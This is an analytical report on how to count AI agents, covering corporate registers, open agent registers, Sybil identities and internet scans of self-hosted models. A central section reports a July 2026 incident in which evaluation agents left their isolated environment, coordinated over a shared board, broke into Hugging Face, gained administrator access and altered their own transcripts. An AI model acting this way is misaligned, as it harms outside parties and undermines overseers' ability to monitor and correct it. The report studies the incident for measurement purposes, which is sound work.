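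IBM also has a commercial interest in the result. *AI in motion* recommends "orchestration platforms" for coordinating AI and includes a page promoting IBM's consulting services and software. IBM (2026) also directs readers to the study in a press release promoting its Sovereign Core software. This interest is a reason to want independent evidence, though it doesn't make the survey wrong.

On its blog, the vendor Enterprise DNA changes the figure's meaning further by applying the 18% to agents "running inside their walls", and wrongly attributes it to IBM's survey of technology leaders. That survey is a separate study, IBM Institute for Business Value's *Redefining the tech leader's mandate* (2026), for which IBM and Oxford Economics surveyed 2,000 executives. The blog also changes the date of that study's forecast of more than 1,600 agents per enterprise from 2027 to the end of 2026.

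The forecast is hard to interpret. The executives expected an average of 1,661 agents by 2027, 38% more than at the time of the survey, which implies about 1,200 then. Yet the same study reports growth of 60% to 87% across regions. If both sets of figures measured growth in the average number of agents per company over the same period, the overall rate couldn't be lower than the rate in every region.

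A Salesforce survey cited in IBM's article on sprawl found that the average organisation uses 12 or more agents, about a hundredth of the 1,200. IBM's respondents worked for large organisations, with an average of 33,500 employees, which may explain part of the gap. Differences in what counts as one agent may explain more of it. IBM's technology survey defines an agent as an AI-enabled system that can carry out multi-step actions with limited human intervention, which could describe either a saved configuration or a running session. A customer-service agent handling 500 conversations could therefore count as one agent or as 500.

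These surveys suggest that many companies have gaps in their records. In IBM's technology survey, 70% of executives said teams were deploying technology faster than IT could track it, and more than two-thirds said business units bypassed IT to adopt AI. But the answers don't show how large the gaps are. A company that has missed 2% of its agents and one that has missed 60% would both have to report incomplete inventories.

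A company can estimate how many agents its register misses by comparing the register with an independent source. Suppose it draws a random sample of 500 running agents from its cloud bills and network logs, and finds 460 of them in the register. The register then covers about 92% of agents, with a 95% interval from roughly 90% to 94%. If the register lists 9,200 agents once the company removes dead entries, the estimated total is 9,200 / 0.92 = 10,000, with a range from about 9,700 to 10,300. This is a form of capture-recapture, so it is reliable only if the agents in the bills and logs are as likely to be registered as the rest.

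To help close the gap, IBM's article recommends automated scans of cloud environments and APIs, repeated continuously because new agents keep appearing. *Redefining the tech leader's mandate* recommends refusing to deploy any unregistered agent. A company can enforce this by giving access to its databases and internal tools only to agents with a current lease, which makes the register nearly complete for agents that need such access. But if an employee pastes work documents into an agent on a personal account at home, that agent needs no access to company systems and won't appear in the company's register, cloud bills or network logs.

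## The July 2026 Hugging Face attack: counting agents after the event

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well AI agents can exploit security flaws in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a closed-off environment, but many found they could leave messages for one another in an internal software library they all used. Between 11 and 13 July, some of these agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the attack until 20 July, so investigators had to work out from stored records how many agents had taken part.

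### What the published figures count

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, give three figures:

- OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for the test, starting on 7 July.
- About 1,200 of them used the main message board between 8 and 13 July.
- About 700 of those took part in the attack.

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report before they published it.

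The main text of OpenAI's technical report contains none of these totals. It gives other counts, such as the 41 Hugging Face server workers on which agents ran code and the 22 administrator accounts that agents had created on OpenAI's systems. Neither number shows how many agents there were. Counting the accounts used against Hugging Face would be just as misleading. One agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users and posted them on the board, so hundreds of agents could have appeared to be 14 users.

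All three figures are totals over several days. OpenAI launched further batches on 10 and 11 July, and many of the agents on the board stopped together at about 01:30 on 12 July. The investigators couldn't establish why. The number of agents on the board at any one time was therefore probably well below 1,200.

The first figure is vague because OpenAI withheld the exact number. The share of agents that used the board would be 6% if OpenAI launched 20,000 agents and 1.3% if it launched 90,000.

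The share of agents that joined the attack also depends on which agents are counted. Dividing 700 by 1,200 gives 58%, but Wijk and colleagues also report that over 90% joined. The higher figure covers only the 533 agents that were active during the attack and had been on the board for at least four hours before it began. It leaves out agents that had already finished and so couldn't have joined. Since 90% of 533 is about 480, up to about 220 of the 700 attackers came from outside this group.

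### From transcripts to 1,200 and 700

The investigators' two main records were a copy of the message board, with about 1.2 million entries, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning during one run.

Most board entries were fragments of files, because agents had to split a file into hundreds or thousands of pieces to post it. After reassembling the files, Wijk and colleagues counted over 70,000 messages and files. A separate reconstruction from the transcripts gave about 110,000 messages, which they consider too high, partly because it included messages that agents tried and failed to post.

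The figure of 1,200 agents almost certainly comes from a keyword search. OpenAI searched its ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July for the board's address together with the two letters that agents put at the start of their messages. It found 1,074 transcripts from an internal research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, for a total of 1,196. The other hundred or so transcripts came from an earlier selection.

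An agent could match this search just by opening the list of messages, so a chart by Wijk and colleagues separates agents that had only read the board from those that had written to it. The search could also miss agents that communicated only elsewhere. Another board had started about five hours earlier, although OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages in the software library.

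To get the figure of 700, the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to search all the transcripts and mark passages in which an agent attacked Hugging Face or did something that clearly served the attack, such as searching the internet for Hugging Face credentials. An agent that searched for a password and found nothing could therefore count as one attacker, just like an agent that took control of a server.

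The transcripts contained too much text for people to read in full. Many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Even at one million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would contain roughly a billion words, which would take about 54,000 hours to read at 300 words a minute.

But the AI analysis contained mistakes. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a draft chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Results also depended on how strictly the classifier applied its instructions. It found that at least 20% of agents were interested in tampering with their transcripts, whereas earlier estimates using looser and somewhat broader criteria were about 50%. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models whose agents had carried out the attack. Wijk and colleagues didn't notice it lying in its analysis, but they aren't confident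 they would have.

They give no error rate for the 700. Suppose that 700 of 1,300 agents took part, and that the classifier misses 10% of them and wrongly marks 10% of the other 600. It would report 630 + 60 = 690 attackers, which is close to the true number. But 60 of the agents on its list would be wrongly marked, and 70 attackers would be missing. These errors may not matter for a headline figure, but they do for an investigator who wants to examine every attacker.

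### How the figures grew

Early accounts did not suggest that hundreds of agents were involved. Shivam (2026) writes in Business Standard that OpenAI's July disclosure mentioned one internal model. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasts the 700 with "one or two agents". Much of this apparent growth may come from counting agents instead of models, since the number of models rose only from one to two.

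News reports also differ on the dates. The break-in took three days. The Washington Examiner describes an attack lasting six days, which is how long the board was active within the period under review. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI limited the review to 7–13 July. Wijk and colleagues give the period as 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all their data comes from 7 July onwards. With either period, the 1,200 excludes agents that used similar boards during training in May and a later group that found the main board after 13 July.

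The investigators' own evidence grew with each visit to OpenAI.

| Visit | Transcripts | Estimated coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later 285 | Unknown |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Roughly 30% of activity related to the attack |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A bit over 90% of activity on the board |

OpenAI had chosen the first 285 by searching for signs of intrusion. A count based on them could not have exceeded 285, which is less than half the later figure for attackers.

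To find out how much was missing, Wijk and colleagues took a random sample of 100 messages from the board and looked for the transcript of each message's author. In the second visit, 15 of the sampled messages concerned the attack, and they found transcripts for only three. OpenAI later found six. Fifteen messages are too few for a useful estimate, since three out of 15 is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 4% to 48%. OpenAI then repeated the check with about 300 messages clearly related to the attack. It traced 25% of them, and the true share was probably slightly higher because the search missed some matches.

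With the final set, the investigators traced 99 of 100 messages to an agent, 93 of them to the exact action that posted the message. The rows of their table add up to 101, so one row is probably off by one. They conclude that the agents in their dataset produced well over 95% of the board's activity. The sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim, because the 95% interval for that share runs from about 95% to almost 100%.

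This check is like comparing a live register with cloud bills, but it measures the share of messages covered, which can differ from the share of agents covered. An agent that wrote 500 messages is 500 times as likely to appear in the sample as one that wrote a single message. The board held about 63,000 messages, excluding files. If 1% of them have no known author, one agent could have written all 630, or 630 agents could have written one each. Agents that only read the board can't appear in the sample.

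The count is unlikely to be short by hundreds of agents, because the keyword search should find even a quiet agent if its transcript mentions the board. The search could still miss some agents, since many transcripts end early or lost a section when the agent's environment was reset. The count of 1,200 is therefore probably close to the true number of agents that used the main board, and is more likely to be slightly too low than much too high.

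### Altered records and unreliable names

Agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts. This hardly affects the count of 1,200, because an agent with a partly altered transcript still has a transcript. It could affect the count of 700 more, because that count depends on what the transcripts show each agent doing. An agent that disguised its part in the attack would be left out of that count.

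All the alterations Wijk and colleagues found were small tests, though they acknowledge that more sophisticated ones would be harder to detect. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs available to its graders and monitors. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless those logs differ from the transcripts the investigators read.

An agent that deleted all its records would be missing from every count. Wijk and colleagues saw no agent delete a message or remove past entries from its transcript, but they can't rule it out. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had obtained administrator access to the system that stored it.

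Having two separate records offers some protection, because if an agent deleted its transcript but left its messages, tracing could reveal messages with no identifiable author. But if agents can write to all the logs, even a lower limit on the number of agents is uncertain, since they could invent records of agents that never existed.

Counting the names on the board was less reliable than counting from the transcripts. Agents chose their own names, often based on their tasks, and nothing prevented one from posting under another's name. One did so by accident and posted an explanation. On 13 July, at least 19 agents published keys for signing their messages, but they had signed only 429 messages by the end of that day. Wijk and colleagues were initially unsure whether each name referred to a single agent, but became more confident that it usually did once they could trace messages to transcripts.

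Resets also complicated the count. One agent lost part of its memory in a reset and later found messages it didn't remember writing. Someone who saw only its reactions to these messages could easily have mistaken it for a second agent, but the transcript shows that there was only one.

Messages are also poor evidence that an agent was still running. One agent had started a script that posted automatically, and the script posted a message about three and a half hours after the agent's transcript ends. Wijk and colleagues think the agent was probably still active and that the end of its transcript is missing, but they can't rule out that only the script was running.

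### When one agent takes over from another

The agent that started the main board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. About ten hours later, another agent with the same task and a much larger budget arrived and also chose a name beginning with PHASEONE. The first agent sent it a file of notes, and the second then coordinated the work of hundreds of others. For a time, the investigators thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project. Someone relying only on the messages could therefore have counted zero, one or two agents here.

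The first agent and its successor were separate instances. Each had its own transcript and memory, and the first kept working for a while after the handover, so stopping one would have left the other running. But the second continued the first one's research, so they can reasonably count as one line of work.

The difference grows with longer chains. Suppose five agents each run for two hours and pass their notes to the next. Over ten hours there are five instances, but only one runs at a time. The chain would count as one agent under a cap on simultaneous agents, but an investigator would need to read five transcripts. It would also count as one if we were counting independent plans.

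An agent can continue an earlier agent's work without running at the same time. According to OpenAI, on 19 July agents based on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in storage, and used it to regain administrator access. If OpenAI had stopped all the earlier agents before then, the count would have been zero, but their work would still have been available to later agents.

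### Posts on a public wiki

Outsiders usually have no transcripts. The group behind collusion.wiki found about 18,000 posts by AI agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's, most of them on an old, little-used German-language wiki. The agents had used the wiki to share answers during a web research task, mainly in June 2026. The group believes these agents were not the ones that attacked Hugging Face, so its figures shouldn't be added to the 1,200 or the 700.

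The posts carry more than 3,700 different names, but the number of agents may differ because the agents made up their own names, typically by combining a word related to the task with a date. An agent that changed its name would be counted twice, and two agents with similar tasks and the same date could easily choose the same name. There were about 1,850 agents if each used two names, or about 7,400 if two agents shared each name. Without knowing how often agents changed or shared names, we can't treat 3,700 as a lower or upper limit.

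Dividing the number of posts by a typical number per agent doesn't work either. On the board that OpenAI's ExploitGym agents used, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages after three hours, or about 22 each. By 13 July, the 1,200 agents had posted an average of about 52 each. At these rates, the wiki's 18,000 posts would have come from about 800 or 340 agents, both far below the number of names. There is no good reason to expect either rate to hold on a different site with a different task.

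The number of agents can't be determined from network addresses, because many agents can share an address and one agent can use several. About 98.5% of the edits on the main wiki came from addresses belonging to Microsoft's cloud service, which indicates where the agents ran. Agents that only read the wiki left no posts. In June, the group recorded 380,901 requests from addresses that OpenAI lists for its page-fetching tool, about 21 times the number of posts. Those requests could have come from a few agents checking the wiki constantly or thousands looking at it occasionally.

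OpenAI could probably answer the question by searching its transcripts for the wiki's address, as it did for the message board. According to collusion.wiki, neither OpenAI's final report on the Hugging Face attack nor METR's explicitly mentions the wiki.

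## Public agent registers and false identities

A public agent register is a list, not limited to one company, that agents or the people who run them can join. If joining is free and nobody checks the entries, one person can create as many as they like, and owners who want to hide their agents can leave them off. The register may therefore not provide what was missing for the wiki posts, a single list with one entry per agent.

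### Moltbook's 1.5 million agents

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents modelled on Reddit, opened in late January 2026 and within days claimed 1.5 million registered agents. Researchers at the security company Wiz then found that anyone on the internet could read the site's database, which listed only about 17,000 owners, or one for every 88 agents. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the site did not limit the rate of sign-ups, so a short program could have registered millions of agents by repeating the sign-up request. The site also had no way to check that an "agent" was an AI, so a person could post as one by sending an ordinary web request.

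Fortune (2026) quotes Wiz's Gal Nagli as saying that the site was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". The ratio of 88 to one doesn't prove this, because one owner can run 88 genuine agents. The 17,000 owner accounts may also belong to fewer than 17,000 people, since one person can open several.

Later measurements are much lower. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) found that 184,909 accounts, about 12% of the 1.5 million, had posted or commented at least once between 27 January and 6 October 2026. The number active in a single week peaked near 124,000 during the launch and later fell to less than a tenth of that. *Form Without Function* (2026), which covers 40 days, reports that 92.7% of the accounts with at least five actions had stopped acting before the period ended.

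Even a weekly figure is far above the number of agents running at once. Moltbook's agents mostly use a program called OpenClaw, which typically wakes an agent every four hours or more to check the site, then leaves it dormant. If all 124,000 accounts in the busiest week belonged to agents that woke every four hours and ran for five minutes each time, an average of about 2,600 agents (124,000 × 5/240) would have been running at any moment.

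It is also unclear how many of the active accounts were AI agents. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) covers 175,036 accounts and concludes that nobody can tell from the site's data which were autonomous and which had a person directing or operating them. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to distinguish them by the timing of their posts. An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at regular intervals, while a person prompting an agent or posting in its place is likely to be less regular. Li divided the standard deviation of each account's intervals by their average and treated a result below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and one above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous and 54.8% human-influenced, with the rest in between.

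An outage gives some support to this test. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours, and owners then had to reconnect their agents by hand. Irregular posters made up 87.7% of those active in the first six hours after the restart, well above their overall share, as one would expect if their owners were paying close attention. But a simple script that posts on a timer without any AI would also look autonomous, and an agent that posts only when it finds something interesting would look human-influenced. The 15.3% therefore measures regular posting. The test also doesn't cover the roughly 46,000 other accounts in Li's data, which had too few posts.

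Counting posts or comments would be no better. Li found that four accounts had written 32% of all comments. *Form Without Function* reports that the most active account performed 58,995 actions, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. That account could be a script with no AI, or many agent sessions could be sharing it, in which case even a count of accounts would be too low. Verification doesn't necessarily solve the problem, since *When Agents Talk* (2026) reports that people got past Moltbook's agent verification to run large spam campaigns.

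### Why one participant can present many identities

A Sybil identity is one of several false identities presented by a single participant. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur of Microsoft Research showed that networks can't reliably exclude Sybil identities without an authority that vouches for identities, except under unrealistic assumptions. He assumes an unusually well-functioning network, in which every participant can send messages to all the others and every message arrives within a known time. But participants know each other only through these messages, and one participant with two names can send the same messages as two participants with one name each. The receiver can't tell the two cases apart, as with the rings of three and six nodes.

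The only direct way to show that two identities belong to different participants is to set a task that one participant couldn't do alone. Douceur proves four results about such tests:

- A test has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant to pass. If an attacker has 500 times that participant's resources, the attacker can pass 500 times and present 500 identities.
- If the tests take place at different times, the attacker can reuse the same resources for each one. With a puzzle that takes one minute, even the weakest machine can collect 1,440 identities in a day.
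- Participants may accept an identity without testing it if enough accepted identities, say ten, vouch for it. Once attackers have ten accepted identities, they can vouch for any number of new ones.
- If honest participants run their tests at different times, an attacker can show a different identity to each group of ten. With 1,000 honest participants, the weakest attacker can get 100 identities accepted, because ten participants will vouch for each.

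To keep Sybil identities out, all participants would therefore need nearly equal resources, and everyone would have to test all identities at the same time. If they also relied on vouching, each identity would need more vouchers than there are dishonest or faulty participants in the whole system. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic for large networks. They are just as unrealistic for AI agents, which run on anything from a laptop to a data centre. Many agents would also miss a simultaneous test because they may exist for only a few minutes.

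The alternative is a trusted authority that gives each participant exactly one identity, as a company can do for its own agents. But *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offers no method for ensuring this. In practice, the authority has to check participants manually or in person, which is expensive in a large system.

### What fees, puzzles and identity checks limit

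A fee makes false identities more expensive. Suppose a promoter has $5,000 to make a new service look popular, and an honest company starts 120 five-minute agent sessions an hour, or 2,880 a day. The table shows what each could do at different fees.

| Fee per identity | False entries the promoter can buy | Company's daily cost for one identity per session |
|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | 500,000 | $28.80 |
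| $1 | 5,000 | $2,880 |
| $50 | 100 | $144,000 |

At $1, the company would probably buy ten identities once and have successive sessions share them, since ten sessions run at a time on average. If the promoter spends the whole budget, the register has 5,010 entries for ten running agents. Raising the fee to $50 reduces this to 110 entries, still eleven times the number of running agents. The company's ten entries cover 2,880 different instances each day, so they are far too few for an investigator who wants to examine every instance. The number of entries people can afford at a given fee depends on their budgets, not on how many agents they run.

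A refundable deposit gives owners a reason to remove entries they no longer need. It also prevents them from using the same money for several entries at once, because each deposit stays tied up for as long as its entry exists. With a $50 deposit, the promoter can have at most 100 entries at a time. But someone with plenty of cash loses only the interest, about $2.50 a year per entry at 5%. Confiscating deposits for false identities would again require a trusted authority to decide which identities are false.

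Computational puzzles use computing power to limit how many identities a participant can present. In Douceur's version, the register sends out a random number, and the participant has to find further numbers so that a standard calculation on all of them gives a result ending in a set number of zeros. Each additional zero doubles the average work, but checking an answer takes only one calculation. If all participants have to solve a puzzle for each identity at the same time, nobody can present more identities than their machines can handle. This limit can still be far from the number of agents. A laptop controlling fifty agents whose models run in a data centre might solve only five puzzles in time, while a powerful server with no agents might solve 500.

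Douceur also suggests making each identity store a large amount of random data and repeatedly checking parts of it. Unlike a puzzle, this test can continue for as long as the identity exists, so an attacker can't reuse the disk space for another identity. But it also fills most of an honest participant's disk.

Proof of personhood is evidence, for example from an in-person check or a biometric scan, that an identity belongs to a human who hasn't registered before. If Moltbook's 17,000 owners had all proved that they were different people, the site would have had a reliable count of owners but not of agents. A limit of ten agents per person would have capped the register at 170,000 entries, but owners could still have registered agents that didn't exist, sold their places to others, or run a hundred sessions under one entry.

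Hardware attestation limits the number of machines, but each machine may be running a thousand agents or none. A chip signs a statement with a key that its manufacturer built in, which proves that the identity belongs to a real device of that type. Douceur notes that such schemes still depend on a trusted authority, in this case whoever manages the keys. Some chips can also confirm which program is running. If that program counts the agents it starts and prevents others from running, an auditor could trust its count for that machine. This method comes closest to counting instances, but it covers only machines whose owners agree to use the program.

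### What an entry in a blockchain register proves

A blockchain is a public record maintained by many computers, so that no single company controls who can add to it. ERC-8004 is a standard for registering AI agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, and its first register opened on 29 January 2026. According to Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Identity Registry* (2026), each entry stores a number, the owner's address and a link to a file that holds the agent's name, description and services. Under Ethereum's text of the standard, the file can also list ways to establish trust in the agent, but this is optional. Without such a list, an entry only helps others find the agent.

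An entry in a blockchain agent register proves that someone paid to add it and that a particular address owns it, but not that the agent is an AI, is running, or has no other entry. In *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a developer describes having one agent registered separately on three blockchains, with no proof on any of them that the entries belong together. Adding up the entries in all three registers would count this agent three times.

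Registrations have grown very quickly. ASPERN's *Where agents are being paid* gives 588,846 registrations from about 8 October, and its *Where anyone was rated*, on a site that tracks blockchain activity, gives 2,361,344 in early December 2026, with 2,067,164 distinct owners. ASPERN's reliability is hard to judge, but its October figure is consistent with an independent source. Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Explorer* listed new entries numbered 357,491 on BNB Chain and 95,658 on Base in late September. Each register numbers its entries in order, so those two blockchains alone had about 453,000 registrations.

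By the end of October, ASPERN's *Agent-rail traffic, day by day* gave 1,684,273 registrations, an increase of about 1.1 million in three weeks. The number of owners rose by almost as much, but an owner is only a blockchain address, and anyone can generate new addresses for free, so the increase may not represent a million people. The number of entries with a readable description file rose by only 6,400. The cause of the surge isn't known, but a few programs that created a new address for each empty entry could have produced these figures.

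Lehmann (2026) similarly found in *AI Agents in the Ethereum Ecosystem (ERC-8004)* that only 87,754 of 1,172,447 registrations (7.5%) had a valid, working link to a file.

The most detailed study, *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026), covers an earlier period. It includes all 173,473 registrations on Ethereum, BNB Chain and Base up to 13 May 2026. Roughly 12,000 of them had a valid file that listed at least one service, or 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Chain and 15% on Base. The abstract calls these services "live", but the paper's classification checks only whether the file declares a service. *From Agent Identity to Agent Economy* (Mafrur and Khusumanegara, 2026) found a service record for only 67 of the first 10,000 entries on Ethereum.

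These figures don't give an upper limit on working agents, because an agent can run without a file or a declared service. OB-David, in *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, classes about 95% of some 34,000 agents on Ethereum as inactive, based only on traces on the blockchain. Most agent services operate off the blockchain, as OB-David acknowledges, so an agent classed as inactive could be busy.

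Checking whether the listed services respond is more informative, but it counts responding hosts rather than running agents. On 2 December, ASPERN tried 2,520 of the web hosts that agents had given as addresses, and 369 responded successfully. One host can serve thousands of agents, and a host can respond when none of its agents is running.

Counting owners instead of agents isn't reliable either. Mafrur and Khusumanegara found that ten addresses owned 51.4% of the first 10,000 entries, but this doesn't show that ten operators ran half the agents. Xiong and colleagues traced one address on Base that had received 6,975 entries and passed on 6,909 of them to different addresses. It belonged to a platform that registered agents for others. Identical descriptions are also weak evidence of false entries, because two copies of one model with the same purpose are still two instances. The 98,702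 usable descriptions contained only 14,530 different texts.

Good reviews, which ERC-8004 also records, may not reliably show an auditor which agents are genuine. The system stops owners from reviewing their own agents, but they can get around this by using another address. Xiong and colleagues flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Chain and 90.6% on Base as coordinated Sybil identities. At the median cost on Base of $0.0027 per review, 100,000 false reviews would cost about $270.

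### Deployments without an operator

Some deployments may have nobody who could keep a register accurate. In *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, Hu and Rong (2026) distinguish between AI systems for which nobody can identify a responsible person or company and systems whose responsible person is known but can't change or stop them. They compare the second kind with Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency service that didn't use AI. A court sentenced one of its founders to more than five years in prison, but the service continued to run on the Ethereum blockchain.

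Their main AI example is Spore.fun, where each agent issues its own cryptocurrency token and pays for its own computing. When the total value of an agent's tokens reaches a threshold, the agent creates offspring. The number of agents can therefore grow without a human deciding to start a new one, and no operator has a list of them. Hu and Rong studied Spore.fun in an earlier paper. Spore.fun shows that such systems are possible, but it is little evidence of how common they are.

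Observers could count agents' tokens on the blockchain, but a token remains there after its agent stops. Payments for computing would be better evidence because they must continue while an agent runs. However, a payment shows only that someone is renting a machine, not how many agents run on it.

Even a machine's owner may not know which agents are running on it. Hu and Rong describe services that combine rented computing power with secure areas of a chip, which hide what a program is doing even from the machine's administrator. This kind of hardware could make a machine's count of its agents trustworthy, but it can also conceal them. People can also run a model on a home computer without a blockchain, a rented machine or an entry in any register.

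### Why a more accurate total can mean a worse list

Open registers overcount some agents and undercount others, depending on whether their owners gain from appearing numerous or staying hidden. A promoter who wants a platform to look popular has a reason to add false entries, while someone who uses agents for fraud, or wants them to survive a shutdown order, has a reason not to register them.

Suppose 400 agents are running. Their owners have registered 100 of them and kept the other 300 hidden, while promoters have added 900 false entries. The register has 1,000 entries, 600 more than the true number of agents. A new fee then removes 800 of the false entries, but owners also withdraw 50 genuine agents because they decide registration isn't worth the fee. The register now has 150 entries, 250 fewer than the true number. The total is more accurate than before, but the register now lists only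 50 of the 400 running agents, down from 100.

As in the count of Hugging Face attackers, the two errors can cancel out. A register with 300 false entries and 300 hidden agents would have the right total. Without other evidence, the number of entries in an open register is neither a lower nor an upper limit on the number of running agents.

Stricter identity checks mainly reduce false entries. To get hidden agents onto the register, an authority would have to require registration for something they need. A company, for example, can require it for access to its internal tools.

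## Scanning the internet for self-hosted AI systems

A scanner can find AI systems that nobody has registered, because anyone can connect to a program that accepts connections from the internet and see how it replies. Security researchers have used scans to count self-hosted copies of Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own machine, and OpenClaw, the agent program that most of Moltbook's agents use.

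### How a scan works

Every machine that can be reached directly over the internet has an IP address, and programs on it accept connections on numbered ports. Ollama normally uses port 11434 and has no built-in password check. By default it accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, but the standard instructions for running it in Docker, a tool for packaging software, can open it to the whole internet.

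Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned for Ollama every day from 14 February 2025 to 13 February 2026 and obtained data for 362 of the 365 days. Each scan had four steps:

1. The scanner tried port 11434 at every public address in IPv4, the older of the internet's two address systems, which has about 4.3 billion addresses.
2. It kept only the addresses that sent back a valid Ollama reply, because other software can use the same port.
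3. It requested a list of installed models from each of these addresses, and the Ollama version number.
4. It counted each address once for that day.

On an average day, 13,254 addresses responded. Over the year, 152,137 different addresses responded, more than eleven times as many. About a quarter responded on only one day, and the median address responded on five days. Xu and colleagues conclude that most endpoints that were ever exposed are no longer active. That is true of the addresses, but some of the machines may still be active at new ones.

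The turnover figures are also easy to misread, because many of the addresses that appeared each day were not new. On average, 775 addresses appeared and 761 disappeared each day. Over the roughly 340 days covered, that makes about 264,000 arrivals. But the study found only about 142,000 new addresses after the first day, so nearly half the arrivals must have been addresses returning after an absence. Some owners had probably switched a machine off for a while, and some machines may have failed to answer one day's scan.

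### 7.2 million observations of 175,000 hosts

The most widely quoted count of Ollama systems comes from SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*. SentinelLABS, the research group of the security company SentinelOne, worked with Censys, which scans the whole internet continuously. Over 293 days, they recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 unique hosts in 130 countries. SentinelLABS doesn't define a unique host or explain how it removed duplicates. If it counted IP addresses, as Xu and colleagues did, a machine that changed its address would count more than once.

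Most of these hosts were rarely online when the scanner looked. It found 36% of them only once. It found about 23,000 hosts (13%) more than 100 times each, and these accounted for nearly 76% of all observations.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how many hosts were online at once. The 23,000 persistent hosts account for about 5.5 million observations, an average of 241 each. *The silent substrate*, a Computer Weekly article by Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, who did the research with Silas Cutler of Censys, reports that these hosts stayed online for an average of four to five months. The scanner thus observed each of them about 1.6 to 2 times a day on average. If it observed the other hosts at the same rate while they were online, the average of 24,700 observations a day came from about 12,500 to 15,500 hosts. That is close to the daily average of 13,254 in the other study, and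 less than a tenth of 175,000.

Bernadett-Shapiro calls the 175,000 "a floor, not a ceiling", partly because the scan missed some deployments. But it isn't a lower limit on the number of hosts online at one time, since most were never online together. It may not even be a lower limit on the number of machines that ran Ollama during the period, if many of them changed addresses.

### Addresses and machines in the Torpig botnet

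Researchers have rarely been able to compare a count of addresses with a reliable count of machines. One exception is a study of Torpig, a network of infected computers (a botnet) that stole bank details and passwords. *Your Botnet is My Botnet* (Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues, 2009) describes how researchers took over Torpig for ten days by registering the domains that its machines would contact next. Each machine then reported every 20 minutes to the researchers' server instead of the criminals'.

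Every report included an identifier that the malware calculated from the machine's hard disk. The researchers received 180,835 different identifiers, but in 2,079 cases the same identifier came with conflicting details, such as two operating systems. They therefore counted combinations of identifier, operating system, language setting and malware version, which gave 182,914 machines. After removing 114 that seemed to belong to other researchers or curious outsiders, they had 182,800.

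These machines used 1,247,642 IP addresses, nearly seven times their number. Internet providers often assign addresses from a shared pool, so a customer may get a different one after reconnecting. One infected machine changed address 694 times in the ten days. Providers also differ in how often they reassign addresses, so ranking countries by address count gave the wrong order.

| Country | Addresses | Machines | Addresses per machine |
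|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 383,077 | 46,508 | 8.2 |
| Germany | 325,816 | 24,413 | 13.3 |
| United States | 158,209 | 54,627 | 2.9 |

Shared addresses lower the count, because a home or office router usually gives all the machines behind it a single public address. Stone-Gross and colleagues identified 9,336 infected machines on private networks that shared 2,753 public addresses, so a count of addresses would have missed more than two-thirds of these machines. For the botnet as a whole, address changes raised the count by much more than sharing lowered it, and the total was far too high.

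The longer the count lasts, the more counting addresses overstates the number of machines. Within an hour, the number of machines was only 1.3% below the number of addresses, because few machines changed address that quickly. Over the ten days, new addresses kept appearing at about 4,700 an hour, although more than three-quarters of the machines had appeared in the first two days. A steady rise in addresses is therefore weak evidence that more machines are joining. Even the correct total of 182,800 machines was nearly four times the average number online at once, about 48,500.

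The ratio of seven addresses to one machine doesn't apply to Ollama hosts. Torpig infected personal computers, many of them on home connections, whereas a large share of Ollama hosts are rented servers. The two studies also lasted different lengths of time.

Changing addresses distort a daily scan much less than a log of incoming reports. Suppose a machine spends half the day at one address and half at another, and the scanner tries each address once, at a random time. The scanner has a 50% chance of finding the machine at each address, so it may count the machine twice or not at all, but on average it counts it once. The average of 13,254 is therefore a better guide to the number of reachable Ollama hosts than either study's cumulative total.

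### Decoys and unusual ports

A host that replies like Ollama may be a honeypot, a decoy that security researchers set up to attract attackers and record what they do. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) reports about 21,100 hosts that appeared to run Ollama on one day in September 2025. More than half were in a single Amazon network, and over 70% of those Amazon hosts offered 49 or more different services. No host at Hetzner, a German hosting company, offered more than 26. Censys concluded that many of the Amazon hosts were decoys and excluded every host with more than 45 services, which left about 10,600.

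This rule is only approximate, because it removes any genuine server with 46 services and keeps a decoy that imitates only Ollama. The similarly named *OllamaDrama* (2026) describes four decoys in cloud and university networks for studying attacks on exposed language-model systems. Without a way to recognise such decoys, a scan would count them as real deployments.

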